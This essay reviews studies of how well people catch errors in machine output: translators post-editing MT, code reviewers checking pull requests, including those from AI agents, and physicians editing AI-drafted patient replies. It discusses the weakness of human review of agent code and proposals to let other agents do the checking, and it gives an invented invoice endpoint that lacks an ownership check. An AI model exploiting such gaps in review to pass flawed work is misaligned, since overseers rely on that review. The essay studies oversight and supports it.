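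The more serious limitation is that the two drafts contained different errors. The second prompt asked the model to avoid awkward, English-sounding French, which an editor can spot without consulting the source. Suppose students miss 30% of awkward phrases and 70% of errors of meaning in any draft. If the literal version had 16 awkward phrases and 15 errors of meaning, they would miss 49% of its errors. If all 24 errors in the idiomatic version were errors of meaning, they would miss 70%. These invented figures reproduce the result almost exactly without assuming that fluency made students less careful.

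That is an extreme case, and Scourneau and De Faria Pires did not report how many errors of each kind the drafts contained. To test whether fluency itself hides errors, researchers would need to put the same errors of meaning into both drafts. The distinction matters less to a manager deciding how far to rely on post-editing, because under either explanation post-editors correct a smaller share of the draft's errors.

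An older experiment has the same difficulty. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) repeated a 2014 study after Google had replaced its statistical system with a much more fluent neural one. The statistical system built sentences out of phrases from existing translations. Both times, Japanese students of English edited a translation of the same 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. They corrected 77.7% of the 31 major errors in the statistical draft and 68% of the 10 in the neural draft. The average number of major errors left after editing fell from 6.9 to 3.2.

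Yamada describes the difference in correction rates as not significant, and the two groups consisted of different students. By his account, the statistical system had made many errors that people find easy to spot, such as untranslated words and broken syntax. The neural system made fewer of these, and its remaining errors were close in mix to those in the students' own translations. Editing works best when the editor is good at what the machine does badly, and the students had less of that advantage with the neural system.

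The source passage says that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT Computer, Jobs's other company. The draft said that Amelio had moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. Most students left this alone, and the sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors that remained. In another sentence, the source says that Jobs "was credited" as executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the draft said that he "became a member" as executive producer. Some students saw that this made no sense and changed it to say that he had invested money, which fits his biography but not the source. Yamada attributes both failures mainly to the students' limited English, which looking at the source more often would not fix.

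Newer evidence from Minder and colleagues suggests that the kind of error in a draft matters as well as the number. In their study of abstracts about language technology, DeepL produced the best raw translations, but the best edited texts came from Systran drafts (89.7 points out of 100, compared with 84.5 for DeepL). About 90% of Systran's errors concerned language or terminology, while about a quarter of DeepL's altered the content. Editors may have found Systran's errors easier to fix. The annotated sample was only 24 abstracts, so differences between the texts or editors could also explain the result.

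### What is known about professionals

Most of these experiments used students, who probably miss more errors than experienced translators do. The available figures for professional work are better but come from older systems. Yamada cites a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes of English-to-Italian translation in a business setting, where post-editors correctly revised 85% of the machine's errors. Fluency errors declined, but a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained.

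In *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, Picinini and Ueffing (2017) studied the machine errors that one translator accepted while editing about 15,000 words of eBay product descriptions, which a statistical system had translated from English into Portuguese. After a second expert corrected the translator's work, the researchers counted 270 of these "bias errors", or 18 per 1,000 words. By their rule of thumb, a high-quality translation has no more than two errors per 1,000 words.

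The largest groups of errors were general mistranslations (56) and words with several meanings (54). In one description, "neck pain" became throat pain, and in another, compartments lined with fleece became compartments aligned with fleece. There were 16 omissions and only 4 additions. Grammar, agreement, word order and spelling together accounted for about 40 errors. The study does not give the number of errors of each kind in the original draft, so its counts cannot be used to calculate detection rates or to conclude that the translator was much better at catching language errors.

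The name "bias error" also implies a cause. Picinini and Ueffing wanted to count only cases where the translator had read the machine's suggestion and chosen to accept it, so they looked for stretches of text with unusually few changes. The translator had not edited one stretch properly, around segment 441 of 713, and they left such segments out. This sensibly separates misplaced trust from skipped work, but it can't identify a translator who read a sentence without comparing it with the English. The skipped segments matter just as much for estimating what reaches the customer.

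Counting corrections instead of remaining errors creates a different problem, because two editors can make very different numbers of corrections to the same draft. In *What Do Post-Editors Correct?*, Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia (2021) had four professional translators edit machine translations of a 791-word extract from a cancer research paper, translated from English into Spanish. Two edited a statistical draft and two edited a neural one. The two who edited the same statistical draft made 94 and 204 corrections.

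Some of the gap was a matter of taste, since one translator made 3 stylistic changes and the other made 39. But they also differed on accuracy, where the first made 46 corrections and the second made 72. Either the first translator missed many errors or the second changed things that were already right, and the study can't be used to tell which, because nobody had marked the errors in advance. They were closer on what the annotator classed as critical errors, with the first correcting 11 and the second 13. That is mildly reassuring, although they may not have corrected the same errors.

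On average, the translators made 35.5 accuracy corrections to the neural draft and 59 to the statistical one. This might mean that the neural draft had fewer accuracy errors, that the translators noticed fewer of them, or both. A company that judges a machine translation system by how little its translators change would have trouble telling whether a draft has fewer errors or its errors are harder to notice.

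### Light and full post-editing

Clients often choose between two levels of post-editing. In light post-editing, the editor tries to make the translation correct and understandable while keeping as much of the draft as possible. Full post-editing is meant to produce a text that reads as if someone had written it in the target language. The two levels differ mainly in style and consistency, and both require the editor to check the meaning.

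Even light post-editing requires comparing the translation with the source. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) told students doing a light post-edit to convey the correct meaning, use correct grammar and check that nothing was missing or added. Students were to change a sentence's structure only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of post-edited translations, reproduces the instructions its linguists received for full post-editing. These also require approved terminology and a suitable tone, and their first step is to compare the source with the machine's suggestion. A client might easily mistake editing without that comparison for light post-editing.

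Koponen and Salmi examined the work of five students who edited a Finnish translation of a 385-word English text. The students made 397 necessary changes to individual words, 20 of them incorrectly, and failed to make another 36. They missed about 8% of the necessary changes, a far smaller share than students missed in the newer experiments. Of the missed changes, 24 would have corrected language errors that did not necessarily affect the meaning, and four would have added missing words that carried information. One student accounted for more than half of the missed changes.

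The figure is probably low largely because of the task. The researchers did not count inconsistent terms as errors, because light post-editing tolerates them. The Finnish drafts were also poor enough to make many errors obvious. In one sentence, the BBC promised to publish readers' names "unless you ask us not to", and the machine produced something like "except if you ask us to be". The error reversed the meaning, but the sentence was also visibly broken, and all five students changed it. By contrast, only half of the students in the 2026 experiment restored the missing "European".

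Nobody in these studies gave the same draft to two groups with different instructions, so the studies can't show how the errors left by light and full post-editing differ. Minder and colleagues do describe the errors that remained after editors tried to make abstracts fit for publication in a French journal. The raw translations had between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system, while the edited texts had 1.6 when field experts edited them and 2.6 when translators and linguists did.

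Incorrect terms and distortions of meaning were among the five most common remaining errors in both groups. Omissions were in the top five only for the field experts. Their texts had better language and terminology than the other group's, but a larger share of their errors concerned content. The researchers had encouraged these experts to edit translations of their own papers. An author who knows what the abstract should say may mentally fill in information missing from the French and feel little need to check the English.

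## What code reviewers find and what they pass

A code reviewer usually has less to check against than a post-editor who can read the source text, and may have only a short description of what the change should do.

On GitHub and similar sites, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, a set of edits that somebody must accept, or merge, before they become part of the program. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the added and removed lines file by file. In the usual cycle, described in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014), the reviewer accepts the change or sends it back with comments, and the programmer revises it until the reviewer is satisfied. This lightweight process has largely replaced formal inspections, in which a group read the code line by line in long meetings.

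Code reviewers don't have to run the program. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 developers and testers at Microsoft review changes. When reviewers had trouble understanding a change, they read its description, tried running the code or asked the author, but the review tool gave them little beyond the diff and the comments. Code review is partial even when the reviewer reads every changed line, because most of the surrounding program is out of view and the reviewer usually has to work out what the code does without seeing it run.

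### What reviewers' comments are about

Researchers distinguish functional defects, which may make a program fail when it runs, from maintainability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change. Using `<` where the specification calls for `<=` is a functional defect, and a misleading variable name is a maintainability defect. The distinction resembles the one between accuracy and fluency errors. A reader can identify most maintainability defects from the code alone, but often needs to know what the program should do to identify a functional one.

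Four studies measured how much of each kind of problem reviewers deal with. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) draws on nine reviews that Mäntylä observed at a company that makes engineering-design software, and on defect logs from 23 student reviews. Bacchelli and Bird sorted comments from Microsoft's review tool. Beller and colleagues compared code before and after review in two open-source projects, so they counted changes rather than comments. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a two-page summary of a talk, gives figures for Microsoft but not the number of comments examined.

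| Study | What the researchers counted | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Defects found (388) | 77% | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Defects found (371) | 85% | 15% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | Comments (570) | 29% | 14% |
| Beller and colleagues | Changes made during review (over 1,400) | 69–81% | 19–31% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Comments (number not given) | At least 50% | About 15% |

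The Microsoft percentages are lower because many comments concern neither kind of defect. The second largest group in Bacchelli and Bird's sample was questions about the change and their answers. Among only the comments about defects and code improvements, 32% concern defects, close to the top of the range Beller and colleagues found. In all four studies, maintainability problems make up well over half of what reviewers find wrong.

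The functional defects that reviewers raise tend to be small. Of the 78 comments about defects in Bacchelli and Bird's sample, 65 concerned logic, such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement, and only five concerned security. Some interviewees said reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy. One senior developer had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems in the same change.

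More than half of the maintainability defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded in company reviews concerned structure, such as duplicated code or a function in the wrong part of the program. Only about a tenth of all the maintainability defects they recorded concerned layout. Structural defects slow later work on the program. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, adding features to a poorly structured version of a program took 28% longer than adding them to a better one, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

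### Few comments about bugs, or few bugs

The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* claims more than a count of comments can show. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments, 15 of them about functional defects. They found every such defect if the code had 15, but only a quarter of them if it had 60. The share of comments about defects is 15% in both cases, and it would fall if the reviewers wrote more about naming while catching the same bugs. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Boehm and Basili's estimate that reviews catch 60% of product defects, which is compatible with every row of the table.

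Some evidence suggests that reviewers had few functional defects left to find. In both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings, programmers had tested their code before the review. In one of the older studies the paper uses for comparison, the code had to pass only a minimal set of tests beforehand, and reviewers found a larger share of functional defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius think the lighter testing probably explains the difference.

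Reviewers' accounts suggest that they also miss defects. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of 873 programmers, finding defects ranked as the part of review that requires the most understanding of the change. Some interviewees admitted that they look only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors judged a third of the comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third time reviewing it.

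*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) tracked files after review in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Files that later appeared in a bug fix had 12% higher odds of having received a review comment, so a comment is not a good sign that reviewers caught a file's bugs. The comments may still have helped, since reviewers probably comment more on difficult files, which might have needed even more fixes without the comments. A file with no comments may be correct, or the reviewer may have skipped it.

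### Security flaws that reviewers weren't looking for

Planted defects avoid this problem because the researchers know how many there are. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most with at least three years' professional experience, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each of the two versions of the change contained one security flaw, a failure to check what a user had typed.

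In one version, the program pasted the user's input straight into a database query. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code where the program expects something like an employee number. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so an employee could gain by entering a negative number. Of the 80 reviewers who saw the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who saw the second.

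The underlying mistake was the same, but SQL injection shows up as a recognisable line of code that many programmers have seen in textbooks. The missing range check has no such line, so the reviewer has to imagine somebody typing a negative number.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had overlooked the missing range check did. After both rounds, the detection rates were 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the missing range check. It seems many reviewers knew about SQL injection but had not been thinking about security, while a general warning did little to help them notice the missing range check.

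The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found in the first round and nobody else reported in the second. Not everyone looked again, and those who did were searching for a security flaw, so this is only weak evidence that warning reviewers about one kind of defect distracts them from others.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a second experiment, tested instructions given before the review. In it, 150 people reviewed a 160-line change that let users register for a website. The change contained two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants received a security checklist as well as the instruction, either a general one with 22 items or a seven-item one tailored to this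 change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found password in log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review as usual | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The published table gives 61% for the last figure, but its own counts are 28 out of 41.)

With the instruction, the share of reviewers who detected MD5 roughly tripled, and the share who detected the logged password rose from one in 33 to almost half. The paper describes detection as eight times as likely with the instruction, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists added no measurable benefit, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. Mäntylä and Lassenius suggest dividing the classes of defect among several reviewers instead.

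Some explanations from the uninstructed group describe partial review. One participant read for structure, readability and architecture instead of security. Three said finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility. One of them assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment, but in a company without one, nobody would have checked.

Telling reviewers to look for security issues takes little effort and is clearly worth trying, but more than half of those who received the instruction still missed the logged password. Everyone in the experiment reviewed code that contained both flaws, so we don't know how often instructed reviewers would flag safe code. The code had no planted bugs of other kinds, so we also can't tell whether concentrating on security made reviewers miss more ordinary bugs. The instruction might also lose its effect over time if people saw it on every pull request.

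### A change that reads well

Here is an invented example. A company wants customers to be able to download their own invoices, and an AI agent proposes this code:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def download_invoice(invoice_id):
    """Send the requested invoice as a PDF."""
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        abort(404)
    return send_pdf(invoice)
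```

The function requires the user to log in, looks up the invoice by number, and returns a "not found" error if there isn't one. Otherwise it sends the invoice. The names are clear, the comment is accurate, and the code handles the obvious error. But nothing here checks that the invoice belongs to the person asking for it. A customer with invoice 1041 could change the number in the web address to 1042 and read somebody else's. Two more lines before the last one would prevent this:

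```python
    if invoice.customer_id != current_user.customer_id:
        abort(404)
```

A reviewer who reads for maintainability has nothing to object to. The line `@login_required` may even reassure someone who glances at the code for security. Running the program in the obvious way wouldn't expose the defect, because a customer who requests their own invoice gets the right file. A tester has to log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice.

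The only clue in the company's request is the word "own". If the pull request description says just "Add invoice download", the reviewer has to know or guess that invoices are private. Even then, the diff doesn't prove that the check is missing. `find_invoice` might already search only the current customer's invoices, and the diff won't show that function if the author didn't change it. Reviewers will raise many false alarms if they query every function like this one, but they will sometimes be wrong if they assume that the check is somewhere else. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed the MD5 flaw after assuming that another part of the software could change the setting.

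Still, this reviewer is better off than an editor who has to find a dropped "not" without the original text, because the reviewer can open the file that contains `find_invoice` or write the test with two customers. An instruction to think about security might prompt them to do so. But neither experiment by Braz and colleagues tested a missing authorisation check, and in the closest case, the missing range check, most reviewers overlooked the problem even after the warning.

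### Where a file appears in the list

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether this order matters. They asked 106 people to review a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

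One bug was in a function that calculated discounts. A comment above the code said customers at levels 2 to 4 should receive 10%, but the code left out level 2. Reviewers found this bug more often when its file came first (34 of 56, or 61%) than when it came last (18 of 50, or 36%). The other bug was a missing `break`, the statement that stops one case in a list from running into the next, and it made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

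The paper describes the first result as 64% lower odds, which Rahman and colleagues repeat as a 64% difference in likelihood, but the detection rate fell by 25 percentage points, or about two fifths. Participants also had the first file on screen for longer, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. About three quarters of them thought the position of the bugs had not affected them.

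The discount bug is like the errors that post-editors miss even with the source text on the screen. The rule was written in plain English a few lines above the code, so reviewers could find the bug by comparing the two, but 54 of the 106 missed it.

In real projects, the effect of position looks smaller. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the share of files that later appeared in a bug fix rose from 56.7% for the first file in a pull request to 61.5% for the thirtieth. These percentages are high because the study included only files that the next pull request changed again. They also don't isolate the effect of position, since only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. The effect of size was clearer, as each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 9%.

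### How much scrutiny agents' pull requests get

AI agents now submit pull requests, and several studies in 2026 measured how closely people review them. Their results depend heavily on what they count as review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects and finds no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of most of the rest. By the study's counts, people took part in the recorded reviews of 5,350 pull requests, or 16% of the total.

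*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses the same public dataset, AIDev, but gives a very different impression. Of 11,048 merged or rejected pull requests, only 1,249 (11%) had no comment from a human. The two studies selected different pull requests and evidently counted different things as human involvement. Neither would detect a careful review by someone who merged the change without writing anything, and a one-word comment doesn't show that anyone read the code.

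According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agent pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. But much of this gap may come from differences between projects. In the study, the average project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests and 30.5% of its human-written ones without human review.

Human review was already sparse before agents were common. Of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected from popular Java projects in that period, only 12% had any review comment from a person. An organisation that adds agents to a process like this will pass many more changes with little human review.

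The people who do review agents' work are also less independent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that people collaborate less in these reviews, and that in some of them the only human taking part is the pull request's own author. The author, presumably the person who gave the agent its task, knows what they asked for and might remember that invoices are private. But if they forgot to tell the agent, they may well forget to check for it too. The study also finds that human review of agent pull requests has become steadily more common, while independent review has grown only modestly.

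### What turns up after merging

The most direct evidence that reviewers missed a defect is a later fix. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) finds that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests have a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human pull requests, which implies a human rate of about 2.8%. Both figures exclude defects that nobody noticed within 30 days, and a defect like the invoice one could easily go unnoticed that long.

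The higher rate for agents suggests that more of their defects get past review, but it could also arise because people watch agents' code more closely after merging it, or because agents work on parts of a program that change more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows why such explanations matter, using data from a company that had told its programmers to double their output with AI. Within a week of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which missed defects should not cause. They seem to have been submitting more work in general, and the study finds no clear increase in bug fixes beyond that.

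That result is reassuring but not very precise, because the study counted any fix by the same author in the same code repository, even if it was unrelated to the earlier change. By this measure, 45.5% of pull requests had a fix within a week, so unrelated fixes could easily hide a modest increase in real defects.

Research on defects that survive merging has a similar limitation to the studies of comments. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examines 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to fix bugs in Python programs. It uses SonarQube, a tool that checks code against a set of rules without running it, to find the problems each change introduced. Most were "code smells", signs of poor maintainability. Bugs were less common but often severe. Agents differed in how many problems they introduced, mostly because some made larger changes. However, SonarQube has no information about what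 the company wanted. It would be unlikely to report a wrong discount or a missing ownership check, so its counts are weak evidence of how common such defects are.

It is also hard to tell in advance which merged changes will need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* finds only minor differences at the time of merging between agent pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. The code itself helps somewhat. The paper cites a model by Rahman and Shihab that uses a change's content to predict whether anyone will modify it after merging. Given one change that people later modified and one they didn't, the model ranks the pair correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

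In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus concludes that people should stop reviewing most agent-written code line by line. He argues that reviewers approve it because it looks correct and the tests pass, and that real scrutiny takes too much effort. He wants other agents to check the code, with people reviewing high-risk changes and those the agents are uncertain about. The experiments with planted flaws give this argument some support, since human reviewers missed many flaws even in short changes. But his evidence that reviewers are bad at finding deep bugs and merely rubber-stamp agents' code is the 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues. That paper predates coding agents and reports what review comments are about, not what reviewers miss.

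A second agent could do some of what human reviewers skip. It could easily open the file that contains `find_invoice` and run a test with two customers. But two agents may fail in the same way, which Monperrus lists as a question for further research. In the invoice example, if nobody wrote down that invoices are private, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that reviews it may both assume that any logged-in customer can read them.

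## Physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Most health systems in the United States let patients write to their clinicians through a portal linked to the medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volumes jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed high. Some record systems now show clinicians an AI-drafted reply, which they can edit and send, or ignore.

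A physician checking an AI-drafted reply is in a similar position to a code reviewer with a one-line description of the change. The reply should fit the patient's message and chart, but a reply that fits both can still be dangerous, because good advice also depends on medical knowledge that neither contains.

### Four flawed drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained an error, which epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes as either an objective inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons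 of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors, and it is fairly clear what a physician would need to catch each one.

| Error in the draft | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | The draft alone if the misspelling is obvious, or the chart's medication list if it looks like another drug |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
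| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message, and the clinical knowledge to see the danger in it |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | The same, with help from the chart if it records diabetes |

The first two appear to be the inaccuracies and the last two the omissions. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, can cause vomiting and stomach pain, as a stomach virus can. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, which may well have been correct for a child who had one. A physician who checks only whether the reply answers the message would find little wrong with it. To catch the error, the physician has to read the message as if there were no draft and work out what might be wrong with the child.

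For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error, so detection rates were between 25% and 35%. Five physicians (25%) caught the error in the ketoacidosis draft. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

For each flawed draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text without fully correcting the error. A clinic that treated any edit as a sign of careful review would have been wrong about those physicians.

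The four errors show that physicians can miss very different kinds of problem, including ones that could kill a patient, but not which kinds they miss more often. The Wilson formula gives a range of 11% to 47% for a detection rate of five in 20, and 18% to 57% for seven in 20, so the differences between the four drafts could easily be chance. Recruiting more physicians would narrow those ranges, but the experiment would still contain only two inaccuracies and two omissions, and any difference between the two kinds might come from those particular drafts. The errors also differ in seriousness. Some physicians may have noticed the typo and left it because the patient would understand, which is hard to imagine with a suspected blood clot.

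### Trust in the drafts

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 95% of the physicians agreed after the task that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate. These ratings are high given that the physicians had missed, on average, two thirds of the flawed drafts.

The ratings make more sense from the physicians' point of view. They were judging the drafts as a whole, and 14 of the 18 had no planted error. They could also count only the errors they noticed. The average physician caught about 1.3 of the four planted errors, so about 7% of the drafts seemed wrong to that physician, when the true figure was at least 22%. Missing errors makes the AI look more reliable, which seems to justify checking less.

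Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The simulation can't test this because only two physicians did not call the drafts trustworthy, too few to compare with the rest. All the physicians had drafts, so we also don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch. If many would have, automation bias explains only part of the result.

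*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), a survey of clinicians who use generative AI for documentation, reports an average verification rate of 70%. It also reports that clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had met errors before checked more. The survey can't show whether those who checked less were complacent or sensibly selective, since an experienced user may skim the passages that are usually right and read the risky ones closely. That strategy works only if users can tell which passages are risky, and they may not recognize the risk in advice about a stomach virus.

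### What physicians write without a draft

Starting from a draft may also change what physicians write. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had six oncologists answer messages from 100 invented cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024.

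The edited replies were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to the replies physicians wrote by hand, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. They also contained more patient education and recommended fewer clinical actions than the handwritten replies. A record of edits would not reveal the missing recommendations, because a physician who doesn't think to add an instruction makes no edit. The handwritten replies show what the same physicians tended to include when they had no draft.

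Part of this shift is harmless. The physicians may have kept GPT-4's explanations because they were useful and the physicians had no time to write their own. The drop in clinical actions is more worrying, because the physicians judged that 7.7% of the drafts could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited, most often because GPT-4 failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* attributes the errors mainly to misjudging urgency and the overall clinical picture rather than to false medical facts. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts in the other study had much the same fault.

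The 7.7% describes the drafts before editing, so it isn't the share of dangerous replies that would have reached patients, and it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. It also leaves out any danger the physicians overlooked, because it depends on their own assessments.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Editing with AI* that physicians who edit AI drafts can still do better than physicians who write alone. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing drafts from GPT-4o. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the edited answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of those edited directly.

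The answers written from scratch averaged about 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited ones. A draft doesn't have to be very good to be more complete than a sentence or two. The questions were general and came without a patient's chart, so the experiment didn't test whether surgeons would notice a draft that conflicted with the chart.

The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. They deleted material in 39 places and added something new in 14. One surgeon left in advice that patients could wash their hair after a week, although he would have said two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another said that when she wrote from scratch, she worried about whether she had forgotten something. A colleague said that with a draft, the work was reading eight lines and deciding what to add and delete. If their experience is typical, physicians who work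 from drafts may pay less attention to what is missing, although the drafts also supply many things they would have forgotten.

### Questions the draft doesn't ask

Sometimes the best reply to a patient is a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

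The example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). No clinician in the study edited live drafts, although Dartmouth's article describes the physician as replacing the AI's suggestion. The researchers compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately, and used a language model to sort the sentences by purpose. They had three sets of clinicians' replies, which differ greatly in how often they include questions.

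| Replies | Ask about symptoms | Ask about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, partly synthetic messages, form with prompts | 79% | 79% |
| Clinicians, real messages, form with prompts | 23% | 9% |
| Clinicians, replies actually sent to patients | 5% | 2% |
| AI drafts with a plain instruction, all three sets | 2% | 5% |

Averaged over the three sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and the AI in 2%. But most of that gap comes from replies that clinicians wrote as if they had unlimited time, on a form with a separate box for each kind of content. In the replies patients actually received, clinicians asked hardly more questions than the AI. They may have been too busy, or may have booked an appointment and asked in person. So whether the drafts are missing something depends on whether we compare them with ideal care or ordinary practice.

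The drafts also contained a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians, and a treatment plan 82% of the time, compared with 19%. In the nausea example, the AI explained the symptom before it had the information it needed.

Physicians will find it harder to notice that a draft should have asked a question than that it left out a fact. If the chart records a penicillin allergy and the draft recommends penicillin without mentioning the allergy, the physician can catch the error by comparing the two, just as a recording of the visit can reveal what a clinical note left out. But if nobody has asked the woman with nausea whether she might be pregnant, the answer isn't in her message or her chart, so comparing the draft with them won't reveal the omission. The physician has to think of pregnancy as a possible cause and then notice that nobody has ruled it out.

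A fact left out of a reply is still in the chart, where the next clinician may find it, but if the reply leaves out a question to the patient, the physician never learns the answer. Later advice may then be given without that information too.

Reviewers also have no complete list of questions to check a draft against. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians each answer the same 40 messages. For every message, at least one clinician asked about symptoms, but all three did so for only 53%. When a patient reported feeling weak, one clinician asked about dizziness and blood pressure, while another asked about weight loss and blood in the stool. Both sets of questions seem reasonable, and a reviewer who saw only one might not notice that the other was missing.

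The drafts in the table came from small models. The researchers also tested three larger commercial models and scored how well they matched clinicians on when to ask about symptoms, with 1 as perfect agreement. Adding follow-up questions to the instructions' list of things a good reply may contain raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.79. The score doesn't measure whether the models asked the right questions. A draft with three sensible questions about nausea and none about pregnancy might reassure a physician more than a draft with no questions.

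### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed a draft for every message. In real clinics, they can ignore the draft and usually do. Hu and colleagues review two pilots in which clinicians used 12% and 20% of the drafts. In a third pilot, use was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later phase that included nurses, and clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that use was low in live pilots and that drafts almost always needed edits before sending.

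Other pilots suggest that clinicians read and edit the drafts before sending them. Hu and colleagues describe one in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In examples, they kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. In another pilot, at New York University, using a draft saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Physicians would probably have saved more time if they had been approving drafts without reading them.

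Physicians in the simulation therefore probably sent a larger share of flawed drafts unedited than physicians in the pilot clinics do. Real physicians may know the patient and have to live with the consequences of a bad reply. But a clinician who discards a draft hasn't necessarily found an error in it. They may find it too long or too effusive, or prefer to telephone. Patients' safety depends more on the drafts that clinicians use.

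In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford ran an AI error checker over 1,570 drafts from live use. Clinicians had used 132 of them. The checker flagged an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Clinicians seem to have avoided many of the worse drafts, although difficult messages might also lead the AI to make more errors and clinicians to write more replies from scratch.

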